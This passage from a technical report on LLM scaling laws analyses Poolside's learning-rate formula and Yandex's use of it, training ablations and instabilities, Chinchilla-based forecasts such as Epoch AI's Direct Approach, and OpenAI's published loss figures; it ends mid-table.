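Poolside also searched for a good mix of training data. For each search, it trained about 60 models of roughly half a billion parameters, each on 60 billion tokens of a different mix. It then fitted a model that predicts test scores from the mix, and used those predictions to choose a better mix. Even if all half a billion parameters were active, one search used 2% of XS.2's compute, less than a sixth of what the learning-rate sweep used.

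In a test on a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the new mix raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 41% compared with a mix Poolside had designed by hand. It raised the score on HumanEval+, a programming test, by 43% and on MMLU by 5%. Scores on four commonsense tests fell by 1 to 7%. Poolside had optimized for several of these benchmarks, including the three with higher scores, but scores also rose by 16 to 39% on tests it had left out of the optimization.

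There is no comparable figure for the learning rate, because Poolside did not train XS.2 at a different one. Still, the data search took less compute and brought visible gains. The resulting mix is also much harder to copy. Poolside published the shares of eight broad groups (30.6% raw code, 25.2% web text and so on) but kept the datasets private, and the search used more than 50 finer groups. A rival can use the learning-rate formula immediately but needs similar data to get much use from the published mix.

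### Checking the formula on other companies' models

Poolside tried its formula on Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. With 32.6 billion active parameters, 15.5 trillion training tokens and a batch of 67 million tokens, the formula gives a learning rate of about 0.00035, while Moonshot used 0.0002. Poolside notes that the two companies' data, schedules and model designs differed, and calls the result "suggestive rather than a validation".

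The check is also weak because nobody knows how close the rate Moonshot chose is to the best one. The same is true of the rates DeepSeek chose for the three recent models whose settings appear in an earlier section. Poolside's formula gives rates 1.4 to 1.8 times as high as DeepSeek's for these models.

All four models have at least 13 billion active parameters, well beyond the sweep's 2.2 billion, and all four used lower rates than the formula gives. The formula may give rates that are too high for large models, or the other developers may have left bigger safety margins than Poolside's 10%, which would make sense for a run they could afford only once.

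### Where Yandex's 0.00016 comes from

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* describes a model with 80 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active. In the main stage of pretraining, Yandex trained it on 17.5 trillion tokens in batches of 33 million. Like Poolside, Yandex used the Muon optimizer. Of the public reports Yandex reviewed, only Poolside's gave an explicit learning-rate formula.

That finding depends on what Yandex read. Zhou and colleagues had published their formula, 38.4588 · N^(−0.2219) · D^(−0.3509), in January, but it would have been hard to use. If N and D are plain counts of parameters and tokens, it gives a learning rate of 0.00005 for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 120 billion tokens, which is below every rate they tested. A reader can't tell whether the formula uses different units or the best rate lay outside the range they searched.

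Yandex's table lists four learning rates for a batch of 33 million tokens:

| Source | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| Poolside's formula | 0.00016 |
| Poolside's formula, doubled to suit Yandex's schedule | 0.00032 |
| Yandex's first estimate | 0.00051 |
| Yandex's final estimate | 0.00082 ± 0.00021 |

Yandex concluded that its own rate was higher even after the adjustment. But recalculating the 0.00016 shows that it was based on the wrong parameter count. The base-10 logarithm of 17.5 trillion is 13.243, so the token term is 0.2661 × 13.243 = 3.524. The logarithm is 10.903 for 80 billion parameters and 9.477 for 3 billion.

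- With total parameters: 4.488 − 0.4639 × 10.903 − 3.524 = −4.094, which gives 0.000081.
- With active parameters: 4.488 − 0.4639 × 9.477 − 3.524 = −3.432, which gives 0.00037.

The correction for batch size is √(33/8.4) = 1.98. It turns these rates into 0.00016 and 0.00073.

Yandex does not state which parameter count it used, but total parameters reproduce its figure of 0.00016 exactly. With 3 billion parameters, the formula would give that rate only for a run of about 5 quadrillion tokens. Poolside defines N as the number of active parameters, so the formula gives 0.00073. The mistake is easy to make because Yandex describes the small models in its own search by their total parameters.

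The corrected figure, 0.00073, is 11% below Yandex's final estimate and well inside its range of uncertainty, but it doesn't account for the difference in learning-rate schedules. Yandex lowered its learning rate in a straight line over the whole run, and it doubled Poolside's rate to allow for that. Doubling the corrected figure gives about 0.0015, which is 1.8 times the final estimate.

Doubling is probably too much. A rate that falls in a straight line to zero averages half its peak, while Poolside's schedule averages about 81%. Matching the averages takes a factor of 1.6, which gives a rate of 0.0012. Poolside used a similar factor for its smaller test models. It trained them with a cosine schedule, which also averages about half its peak, and a rate 1.7 times what the formula gives, although it doesn't say how it chose that rate. Yandex warns against treating its factor of two as a general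 conversion.

Poolside's formula uses active parameters, but its sweep also can't show whether active or total parameters determine the best learning rate, because total parameters were always about seven times the active ones. A version based on total parameters, with the constant adjusted to fit the same runs equally well, would give Yandex's model a learning rate of about 0.0004 before any conversion. The two versions differ most for models far from the sweep's ratio, and Yandex's model has 27 total parameters for every active one.

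Poolside's formula gives a learning rate anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.0015, depending on how a reader resolves these two questions. Yandex's final estimate is near the middle of that range. The formula would have put Yandex in the right region but could not have narrowed it much further.

### What the formula saved Yandex

Yandex saved no compute, because it ran its own search. It trained models with about 5 billion and 10 billion total parameters on 100 billion to 600 billion tokens. At each size and token budget, it varied the learning rate and batch size to find the lowest loss. Poolside had branched several budgets off one run, but Yandex couldn't because its learning rate fell throughout each run. Yandex doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't work out how much compute the search used.

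Refitting was reasonable because published formulas disagree with each other by up to a factor of four, and *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) found that StepFun's formula overshot by about as much on very small models. But Yandex's search covered only two model sizes, and a straight line fits any two points, so the search could not show whether the trend bends.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, ran into this problem with tiny mixture-of-experts models. She fitted a trend to the best product of learning rate and weight decay at two model sizes, then extrapolated it to a model with four times as many active parameters. The prediction was 1.3 to 1.5 times too high.

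Reflection, which released its first open model the same month as Yandex's, borrowed only part of its learning-rate formula. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it took the exponents for training tokens (0.32) and batch size (0.5) from published work and fitted the remaining terms to its own sweeps. Borrowing the exponents saves a rival the long runs, which take the most compute, but the rival must still measure the constant, the part that transfers worst.

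Yandex could have used Poolside's formula as a free check on its own learning-rate estimate. The company's first estimate was 0.00051, which looked high next to 0.00032. But the formula, read correctly, gives 0.00073 before conversion and more after it, which would have suggested that the estimate was too low. Yandex later raised it to 0.00082 for other reasons.

The measurements on a dense model in the previous section suggest that the extra compute grows with the square of the error in the learning rate. If Yandex's final estimate is right, training its model at 0.00073 would have wasted less than 1% of the compute, at 0.0015 between 8% and 17%, and at the misread 0.00032 between 22% and 43%. A rival that overlooked the sentence defining N in Poolside's report could have wasted more compute than the whole sweep used.

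### What new data, architecture and settings each added

Yandex also measured how much its changes improved the model, a comparison few developers have published for a model this large. It trained four versions of the 80-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. The first used Yandex's older data, the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and baseline hyperparameters. The second switched to Yandex's new data, the third added its new architecture, and the fourth added its new hyperparameters.

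| Version | Average score | Change | Facts | Mathematics | Programming | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.03 | | | | | |
| New data | 66.95 | +3.92 | +4.83 | +3.94 | +4.52 | +2.40 |
| New architecture | 68.61 | +1.66 | +1.27 | −0.70 | +2.78 | +3.30 |
| New hyperparameters | 69.12 | +0.51 | +0.95 | +3.33 | −1.25 | −1.00 |

The last four columns show the change in each of the four groups of tests that make up the average. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, which Yandex gave in English and Russian. Data accounts for 64% of the total gain, architecture for 27% and hyperparameters for 8%.

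The gain from data is solid, since all 13 scores rose. The new hyperparameters raised eight scores and lowered five, including a 4.1-point drop in English MMLU-Pro. The average change per test, with one standard error, was 4.2 ± 0.6 points for data, 1.6 ± 0.7 for architecture and 0.5 ± 0.7 for hyperparameters. The average change from hyperparameters is therefore indistinguishable from zero. These standard errors treat the 13 scores as independent, which probably makes them too small.

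Yandex also ran each version only once. Poolside trained one of its test models five times, and the average score over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.26 points, so it ignores differences below 0.5. Yandex's benchmarks and models are different, but a gain of 0.51 would barely exceed that threshold.

The order of the changes also matters, because Yandex tested the new hyperparameters only on top of the new data and architecture. If the baseline settings suited the old architecture better than the new one, part of the last gain comes from correcting that mismatch, and the comparison understates the architecture's contribution. Separating the effects of data, architecture and hyperparameters would take runs of all eight combinations of old and new. Yandex ran four, each using 11% of the compute of the main pretraining stage. The other four would have taken another 46%, which is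 probably why Yandex didn't run them.

The test may also have been biased against the new settings. If Yandex used the learning rate it had chosen for 17.5 trillion tokens, that rate was probably too low for a run of 2 trillion. The best rate for the shorter run is 1.8 times higher under Poolside's formula.

Yandex's biggest omission is the baseline hyperparameters. A poorly tuned baseline can make a new method look better than it is, as Wen and colleagues found with new optimizers. Xin measured this effect for Apte's version of Muon, which weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. When both methods used the same setting, Apte's version matched ordinary Muon with a third less compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.52. After she tuned each method separately, the gain was 1.03. About 90% of the advantage in loss had come from the shared setting, which suited the new method better.

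Her models had at most 15 million active parameters, and the share of the advantage that survived tuning rose from 10% to 21% as the models grew, so the distortion may be milder at Yandex's scale, but the lesson still applies. Yandex is an experienced developer, so its baseline was probably decent. If so, the 0.51 points are the gain from replacing a sensible guess with a careful search, and a newcomer starting from a worse guess would gain more.

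The 0.51 points measure how much a rival would lose by keeping the baseline settings, not how large a search the disclosure would let it skip. Poolside's sweep took roughly 17% of a training run to find a learning rate that may be worth half a point, while its data search took 2% and produced much larger gains.

The same caution applies to the 3.92-point gain from data, which reflects both Yandex's public filter design and its unpublished collection of web pages. Yandex calculated that running its best quality filter, an 8-billion-parameter model, over the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. It first ran filters that need less compute, which cut the total more than tenfold and kept about 95% of the relevant documents. A rival that copies this design saves most of that compute but still has to collect the pages, which Yandex got from its own search engine.

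### Choosing the text to measure loss on

A learning-rate formula gives the rate with the lowest loss on a particular text. Yandex began with the usual choice, documents held back from its training data. It then tested the result by halving the batch size and adjusting the learning rate, which should not have helped if the predicted batch size was near the best one. In a pair of runs on 2 trillion tokens, one used batches of 16 million tokens and the other 8 million. The model trained with the smaller batches scored 0.46 points higher on average, doing better on ten benchmarks, worse on one and about the same on 48.

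With 59 benchmarks and no correction for testing so many, about three would show a difference by luck alone, split between the two directions. The test found more than that, with ten differences in one direction and one in the other. Halving one of the scaling law's predictions improved the average score about as much as the entire hyperparameter step did in the other test. This slightly weakens the case for the scaling law, though the two averages cover different benchmarks.

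Yandex suspected that the problem was the text it used to measure loss. It ranked its experimental models by their loss on various texts and compared each ranking with their ranking by average benchmark score.

| Text used to measure loss | Agreement with benchmark ranking |
|---|---|
| Documents held back from training | 42% |
| Selected web pages | 87% |
| Selected benchmark data | 93% |
| Selected code | 94% |

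If agreement means the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, random guessing would score 50%, and the standard method scored 42%. The alternatives' high scores are somewhat inflated, because Yandex chose the code datasets for their agreement with programming benchmarks, and the benchmark data resembles the tests it is supposed to predict. A fair comparison would use models and benchmarks that played no part in the selection. Still, the gap is large, and web pages scored 87%.

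No single validation text was clearly the best, so Yandex averaged the predictions from several. This raised the predicted learning rate by 61%, from 0.00051 to 0.00082, even though the runs, optimizer and model were the same. The ± 0.00021 comes from the spread between the texts.

This casts doubt on the close match with Poolside's 0.00073. Poolside fitted its formula to losses from its own, code-heavy data mix. If Poolside had measured loss on other text, its constants would probably have been different too. Anyone who copies a formula also copies the choice of text used to measure loss, usually without knowing what that text was.

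Forecasters have a similar problem, because a smooth curve of loss against compute is of limited use for predicting capabilities if loss on the chosen text is a poor guide to which models are better. Poolside plots such curves for its four small models but doesn't give the fitted constants. Yandex's result suggests that forecasters should check what text a published loss was measured on before extrapolating it.

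### An instability that the small runs did not show

When Yandex started a preliminary run at the learning rate its scaling law predicted, the loss spiked. The outputs of the expert layers had been growing rapidly. The smaller models in the search had trained without trouble, so Yandex could not have predicted the problem from the fitted formula.

Yandex first suspected that the learning rate was too high. Lowering it would have been the obvious remedy, and would have thrown away whatever the search had gained. Instead, the team found that it could reproduce the failure in a model with fewer layers, as long as it kept the full width and the number of experts per token. This made experiments much cheaper, and it tried a series of fixes:

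- Two changes to how the model assigns tokens to experts did not stop the growth, although one improved benchmark scores and Yandex kept it.
- Cutting off large values inside the experts lowered scores.
- An extra learned scaling step after normalization reduced the growth but left some extreme values. Combined with the new architecture's way of mixing earlier layers, it worked, but it slowed training by about 5%.

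Yandex adopted a fix that adds a penalty to the loss. For each token, the model takes the outputs of an expert layer, raises e to the power of each, adds up the results and takes the logarithm. The penalty is the square of that logarithm, averaged over tokens and layers. The logarithm is close to the largest output, so the penalty acts almost entirely on large positive outliers. With outputs of 1, 2 and 10, for example, 99.95% of the downward pressure acts on the 10. The penalty does not directly shrink large negative values, but they may shrink indirectly because the outputs share weights.

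The penalty prevented the spike without measurably harming benchmark scores, and avoided the 5% slowdown. On a run of this size, avoiding that slowdown saves more than five times what the first section's invented example spends on its sweep. Any developer can add the penalty in a few lines of code.

Poolside had similar trouble. In early experiments with Muon, its models seemed to train normally until about 450 billion tokens. Then the experts in one layer after another stopped working, until training failed. Rescaling Muon's updates fixed the problem. Later, M.1 became unstable because the GPUs summed certain gradients at too low a precision. Poolside used the fixes in XS.2, which trained without further instability.

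A sweep that stopped at 400 billion tokens would have missed the first of these failures, and even Poolside's longest runs went only slightly past the point where it began. Developers find such problems when large experiments fail. Those experiments take much more compute than a sweep of small models, and smaller ones can't replace them. A rival that reads how Yandex and Poolside solved these problems can avoid some of the failures. Without a fix, it might also have wrongly blamed a good learning rate, as Yandex nearly did.

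## Forecasts built on the Chinchilla constants

Yandex could check Poolside's formula against its own training runs, but most forecasters have no runs of their own. Many have relied on a single published fit, DeepMind's Chinchilla law, to guess the undisclosed sizes of models, project how much text developers will need, and estimate when AI will transform the economy.

### Guessing a model's size from its compute

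Outsiders can sometimes estimate a model's training compute when the developer keeps its size secret. If the developer trained N parameters on r tokens each, the model saw D = r·N tokens and used C = 6·r·N² FLOP. At the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, C = 120·N², so a run of 10^26 FLOP implies √(10^26/120), or about 0.9 trillion parameters, and 18 trillion tokens. At 200 tokens per parameter, the same run implies 0.3 trillion parameters and 58 trillion tokens.

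Because the inferred size depends on the square root of the ratio, a tenfold error in the ratio changes the size only 3.2-fold. But real ratios vary far more than tenfold. GPT-3 and the main pretraining stage of Yandex's 2026 model used the same compute, 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

| | Active parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the 20-to-1 rule | 51 billion | 1.0 trillion | 20 |
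| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.7 |
| Yandex's model | 3 billion | 17.5 trillion | 5,800 |

The spread exists partly because developers train small models for longer than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The rule gives 77 billion parameters for Llama 3 8B's compute, nearly ten times the actual number.

Mixture-of-experts designs add a second unknown, because compute depends on the active parameters and can't be used to infer the total. Yandex's model has 80 billion parameters in total. For Poolside's larger model, the rule gives about 190 billion, which is fairly close to the actual total of 226 billion, but only by luck. For the smaller model, it gives 67 billion, twice the actual total.

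Even for a dense model whose developer wanted the best split of compute between parameters and training tokens, the estimate of model size is rough. The range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter from Besiroglu and colleagues implies that a 10^26 FLOP model has between 0.6 trillion and 2 trillion parameters. The token count of the developer's previous model would help a forecaster more than a more exact optimum.

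### How much text the rule demands

The same algebra projects demand for data, with a hundred times the compute requiring ten times the text. The projected amount depends heavily on which constants the forecaster used. For 10^26 FLOP, the constants DeepMind printed give 50 trillion tokens, the unrounded ones 39 trillion, and the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues 16 trillion. A forecaster who used the printed constants would have expected developers to need three times as much text as the corrected fit implies.

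Newer work has made the projection less certain. *Skaling*, the Meta paper that proposes a different loss formula, fitted both its own form and Chinchilla's to Farseer, a public grid of 404 runs. At 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Chinchilla's form called for about 380 tokens per parameter. The new form gave 20 to 40, as did two estimates that assumed no formula for the loss. Those ratios correspond to 36 trillion tokens in one case and 8 to 12 trillion in the other. (The paper describes this as extrapolating by one order of magnitude, but the largest run in the grid used only 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about 5,000 times less.)

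The new form also doesn't settle whether the best number of tokens per parameter rises or falls as compute grows. It fell on Farseer but rose on Meta's own runs.

The amount of data developers train on has little to do with any of these optima. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens, while the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 3.8 trillion for the same compute.

The Chinchilla formula is also unsuited to predicting how a shortage of text would affect progress. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, point out that researchers calibrated the current laws on plentiful data and a single pass through it. A developer that runs short will repeat text, but D in the formula counts a repeated token as if it were new. The projection can suggest when demand for text will exceed supply, but estimating how much progress would slow requires a formula that discounts repetition.

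### From loss to transformative AI

The most ambitious use of the constants is the Direct Approach, which Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, developed at Epoch AI. It estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It works in six steps:

1. Treat E, the irreducible loss, as the unpredictability of human writing itself. A model with a loss of E would imitate human text perfectly, so L − E measures how far it falls short.
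2. Convert the shortfall into evidence. L − E is the average evidence per token available to an ideal judge who is trying to tell the model from a human. A judge who starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs about 1.76/(L − E) tokens.
3. Allow for human judges, who need more text than an ideal one. Epoch AI's median guess for this slowdown is a factor of 53.
4. Choose how long the model must go undetected. Epoch AI based its range on the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, on the grounds that an AI able to produce such papers could automate science.
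5. Use the Chinchilla formula to find the compute at which L − E is small enough.
6. Project spending, hardware and algorithms forward to find the year in which a developer could afford that much compute.

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla's loss is 0.157 above E. An ideal judge would need 11 tokens to tell its text from human writing, and a human judge would need about 600, or roughly a page. To go undetected for a whole paper, a model's loss would have to be within 0.017 of E.

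Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses this to forecast when transformative AI will arrive. It randomly samples the uncertain inputs many times and counts how often the available compute exceeds the requirement. The published version gives a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029 and a 90th percentile of 2084. Epoch AI cautions that these figures are not its overall view.

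### What the corrected constants change

The model uses DeepMind's rounded constants. Repeating step 5 with each set of constants shows how much the result depends on them. The last column uses 21,000 tokens, the median of Epoch AI's range for the required length.

| Constants | FLOP needed for 5,600 tokens | FLOP needed for 21,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | 2 × 10^31 | 1 × 10^35 |
| Unrounded | 1 × 10^31 | 6 × 10^34 |
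| Besiroglu and colleagues' refit | 2 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^32 |

The correction cuts the requirement by a factor of about 120 for one paper and 400 for the longer text. The same error would have wasted 26% of a developer's compute at Chinchilla's scale, but its effect is much larger here because the forecast extends so far beyond DeepMind's runs.

In May 2024 the research organization Convergence Analysis reran Epoch AI's code with the refitted constants and also got earlier dates. They became much earlier when it used the version of the refit that keeps the five outlying runs. (Its code did not exactly match the interactive model, so the size of the shift is only indicative.)

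The time effective compute takes to grow by a factor of 120 depends on when the growth happens. At a tenfold increase each year, it takes about two years. In Epoch AI's model, growth slows once spending nears a fixed share of the world economy, and after that the same factor can take decades.

The choice of length matters even more. With the printed constants, L − E falls only as C^(−0.154), so going undetected for ten times as long takes about 3 million times the compute. The refit lowers that to about 400,000. When Convergence Analysis raised the required length tenfold in the interactive model, the median date moved from 2033 to 2057. (The version it used had a later starting median than the one now published.)

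Epoch AI allowed for errors in the constants by giving each exponent a standard deviation of 0.05, more than twice the standard error that Besiroglu and colleagues later estimated. But it appears to have drawn the constants independently, although their errors are correlated. A higher β comes with a higher B, so that the formula still matches the measured losses. Raising both published exponents by 0.05 and leaving A and B alone cuts the requirement for one paper from 2 × 10^31 to 10^27 FLOP. It also cuts Chinchilla's predicted excess loss to about a quarter of its value, even though DeepMind had already trained Chinchilla and measured its performance. Some of the early dates therefore probably come from combinations of constants that are inconsistent with the data. Publishing the runs, or at least the correlations between the errors in the constants, would have prevented this.

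### Objections and replies

An outside assessment, *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), identifies two key assumptions: that being indistinguishable from an expert is enough to show an expert's ability, and that models will keep improving as the scaling laws predict.

Critics of the first assumption note that a model can be highly capable without writing like a human. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, which presents the approach, accepts this and treats the result as an upper bound on the difficulty of training such a model. That is a good reply for the original calculation. The interactive model, however, moves the requirement two-sevenths of the way toward 10^25 FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so 10^32 becomes 10^30. Epoch AI made this change to turn the bound into a central estimate, and chose the fraction by judgment.

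A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI* raised three further points. One was to ask why a given loss should correspond to human-level reasoning when existing models already predict the next token better than people do. This can be answered, because the approach compares the model's writing with human writing, and E is the loss of a perfect predictor of that writing, which no human is.

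The commenter's other points are stronger. Loss on web text may differ from loss on scientific papers, and Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that DeepMind's fit applies only to the models and data DeepMind used. Important papers also go beyond everything published before, so an AI model could learn to imitate papers without learning to make discoveries. An ideal judge would notice that the discoveries were missing, but a human judge who needs 53 times as much text might not, which undermines the claim to an upper bound. Assuming a less perceptive judge also makes the forecast date for transformative AI earlier. When Convergence Analysis assumed that people are only two to five times slower than an ideal judge, the median forecast moved to 2076.

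Barnett and Besiroglu think the required length is an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law. They propose measuring the slowdown by showing volunteers text one word at a time and recording when each reader becomes 90% sure of its source. They also suggest testing the method on games such as chess and Go, where the compute needed to match people is already known. Until someone does this, two of the most important inputs come from polls of Epoch AI's staff.

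Better forecasts of the other inputs don't resolve the disagreement. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced some of Epoch AI's values with predictions from a forecasting tournament. Using inputs from superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records, the model produced a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters estimated 3.75%. The tournament's experts gave inputs that produced a 65% chance, but their direct estimate was 16%. Either these people had not thought through what their inputs implied, or they did not believe that reaching the model's compute threshold would produce transformative AI.

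### Testing the formula on models it has not seen

All of these forecasts assume that the formula holds outside the range of the runs used to fit it. Ajroldi and colleagues tested this on a small scale for OpenEuroLLM. As with their learning-rate formula, they fitted two loss formulas to smaller models and tested them on the 1.7-billion-parameter one. The Chinchilla form had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.0174. The Skaling form's was 0.0056, only about twice the variation they had seen between random seeds. On their curve of loss against compute, these errors are equivalent to misjudging compute by roughly 20% and 7%.

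The Skaling form adds one exponent, k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula, in which extra text lowers the loss equally for small and large models. With k below 1, extra text helps large models more. Ajroldi and colleagues estimated k at 0.41, and Meta had found 0.41 on Farseer and 0.31 on its own runs. The close agreement across three sets of runs is good evidence that the effect of extra text depends on model size.

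The interaction is weaker in some data, though. On the runs that Epoch AI recovered from DeepMind's figure, k was 0.77 and the two forms predicted about equally well. *Skaling* suggests that differences in how developers tune their models may partly explain this, since poor tuning can hide the interaction.

A scaling law can fit existing runs closely and still forecast larger ones poorly. On Meta's grid, the Chinchilla form explained 99.2% of the variation in loss among held-out runs inside the fitted range. But for three larger runs, at about 10^22 FLOP, it was off by 5.2% on average, compared with 0.7% for the Skaling form. On Farseer's largest runs, the two forms had similar errors, at 2.5% and 2.3%.

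The Direct Approach's estimate depends far more on the form of the scaling law than on the corrections to its constants. Applied to Meta's runs, the Chinchilla form implies that training a model to write a scientific paper undetected would take roughly 10^31 FLOP. The Skaling form implies roughly 10^39 FLOP, a hundred million times as much. The two curves differ by only 5% at 10^22 FLOP.

Most of that gap comes from how each form divides the loss into a part that keeps shrinking and a constant part, E. E is 1.75 in the Chinchilla fit and 1.14 in the Skaling fit. On Farseer, the Skaling form puts E at 0.03, which is implausibly low for the true unpredictability of text. The paper explains that k and E can offset each other, and that no run is large enough to show where the loss levels off. The Direct Approach depends on determining when a model is within 0.017 of E. Even if the Chinchilla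 form is right, Besiroglu and colleagues' standard error for E is 0.03, which is larger than that margin.

Lourie and colleagues found the same uncertainty about the floor with much smaller models. Their laws extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude. Beyond that, comparing two curves mostly means comparing their floors, which are poorly known.

Their comparison of transformers that normalize before or after each main block shows how this can reverse a forecast. Normalizing before the block worked better at every size where the curves were reliable. When the team fitted a separate floor for each design, normalizing after the block appeared to win eventually, at scales nobody had tested. With a shared floor, normalizing before the block stayed ahead.

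DeepMind's largest pilot run used about 10^22 FLOP. The Direct Approach extrapolates the formula seven to thirteen orders of magnitude past that, depending on the constants and the required length.

### What to publish for forecasters

Raw data from training runs is the most useful thing a developer can release to forecasters. Meta could compare scaling-law formulas on the Farseer runs because another group had published every loss from them.

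The OpenEuroLLM paper shows that published constants can predict losses poorly even when the original fit was accurate. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the paper's printed Chinchilla constants give a loss of 2.60 and its printed Skaling constants give 2.08, although both fits came within a few hundredths of the measured losses. The printed values are probably averages over many resampled fits, and averaging each constant separately can produce a set that doesn't fit the data. A reader can avoid the problem by refitting the formula to the released runs.

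The runs need to cover a range of tokens per parameter. If every model has the same ratio, the model-size and data terms shrink almost in proportion, and many pairs of constants fit equally well. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) examined this problem using Kaplan's formula. In 183 of 900 fits, the fitting program left two of the four constants practically at their starting values.

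A forecaster who only wants to predict the next model from a developer that keeps its ratio of tokens to parameters fixed can fit loss directly to compute. On Farseer, separate curves of this kind had an average error of 0.77% at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, compared with 0.88% for the Skaling form and 3.47% for the Chinchilla form. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that at a fixed ratio a simple power law also describes benchmark accuracy. Forecasters could then predict accuracy without first predicting loss, and would not have to work out what a given distance from E means.

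Long-range forecasters most need the fitted exponents and the floor, E, with error bars that show how the errors in these estimates are correlated. A developer dividing up its compute can ignore k and E once it has a good fit, because neither affects the best split. It needs A and B, which set the level of the best ratio, and it can check that ratio with a few runs of its own. Learning rates and batch sizes matter to forecasters only as evidence that the developer tuned its pilot runs well enough for the curve to be worth extending.

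## Loss and progress figures released without the training recipe by OpenAI and Anthropic

Leading AI companies rarely release the raw losses that forecasters want. They sometimes publish figures on how good their models are or how fast the models are improving, but withhold the details a competitor would need to copy them. OpenAI did this for GPT-4 in March 2023 and for a series of models in November 2026. Also in November 2026, an outside evaluator estimated how fast Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is progressing, but Anthropic removed most of the key evidence before publication.

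### The GPT-4 prediction

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the form of the scaling law that the company used to predict GPT-4's final loss:

L(C) = a·C^b + c

C is training compute, b is a negative exponent and c is the floor. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after that run began, without using any of the run's results. It measured loss on its own codebase, which it had kept out of the training data, and the prediction was very accurate. With such a large gap in compute, an error of 0.01 in the exponent would have changed the predicted loss above the floor by almost 10%, so OpenAI must have tuned its small runs well.

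OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of problems that require writing short Python functions, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Within a group, the average logarithm of a model's success rate on each problem shrank in magnitude roughly as a power of compute. The predictions held up well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

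The report omits the values of a, b and c, as well as GPT-4's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as its reasons. It planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

The plots show compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 sits at 1. If x is that fraction and C₄ is GPT-4's compute, then C = x·C₄ and the formula becomes:

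L = (a·C₄^b)·x^b + c

The exponent and the floor are unchanged, but the constant in front now equals GPT-4's loss above the floor. A reader who extracted the points from the plot, as Besiroglu and colleagues did with DeepMind's, could therefore estimate how quickly OpenAI's loss fell with compute. The reader could not tell how much compute any model used, but a good outside estimate for GPT-4 would be enough to convert the whole axis back to FLOP.

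Even with the full curve, competitors could not work out how OpenAI had divided compute between parameters and text, or which learning rates it had used. They learned mainly that a developer could predict the results of a very large run from tiny ones, which might make it easier to justify paying for one. Forecasters learned that the trend had held up to GPT-4, but without knowing how much compute GPT-4 used, they could not predict what a run of 10^26 FLOP would achieve.

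### OpenAI's loss since GPT-3.5

OpenAI published much more about its models' losses in November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use loss to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He released the company's own figures as a first step.

The post reports log-perplexity, which is another name for loss. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then averaging the results. Reversing the logarithm turns a loss back into a typical probability. The losses below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

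| | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. OpenAI had measured the loss of 13 models on the same held-out text from its codebase. The researchers plotted loss against release date and fitted a line with one bend. This fit has four unknowns: the starting level, the slopes before and after the bend, and the date of the bend.

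The best fit, which excludes an unreleased internal OpenAI model, puts the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterward, which is 7.1 times as fast. Loss would take five or six months at the new rate, or roughly three years at the old one, to fall from 0.76 to the range where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities.

### Why scaling laws point to a slowdown

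Under a standard scaling law, loss should fall by less each year if compute grows at a steady rate. Suppose the loss is 0.40 above its floor and this gap shrinks as C^(−0.15), where C is compute and the exponent comes from the first section's invented example. If compute quadruples every year, the gap shrinks by 19% a year. The loss falls by 0.075 in the first year, 0.061 in the second and 0.050 in the third.

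For loss to fall faster, effective compute must grow faster. Effective compute counts both the operations performed and any improvement in methods or data that makes each operation more effective at reducing loss. For loss to fall seven times as fast from the same starting point, the logarithm of effective compute must grow seven times as fast, which means raising the yearly growth factor to the seventh power.

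| Yearly growth in effective compute before | Yearly growth needed for a sevenfold faster fall |
|---|---|
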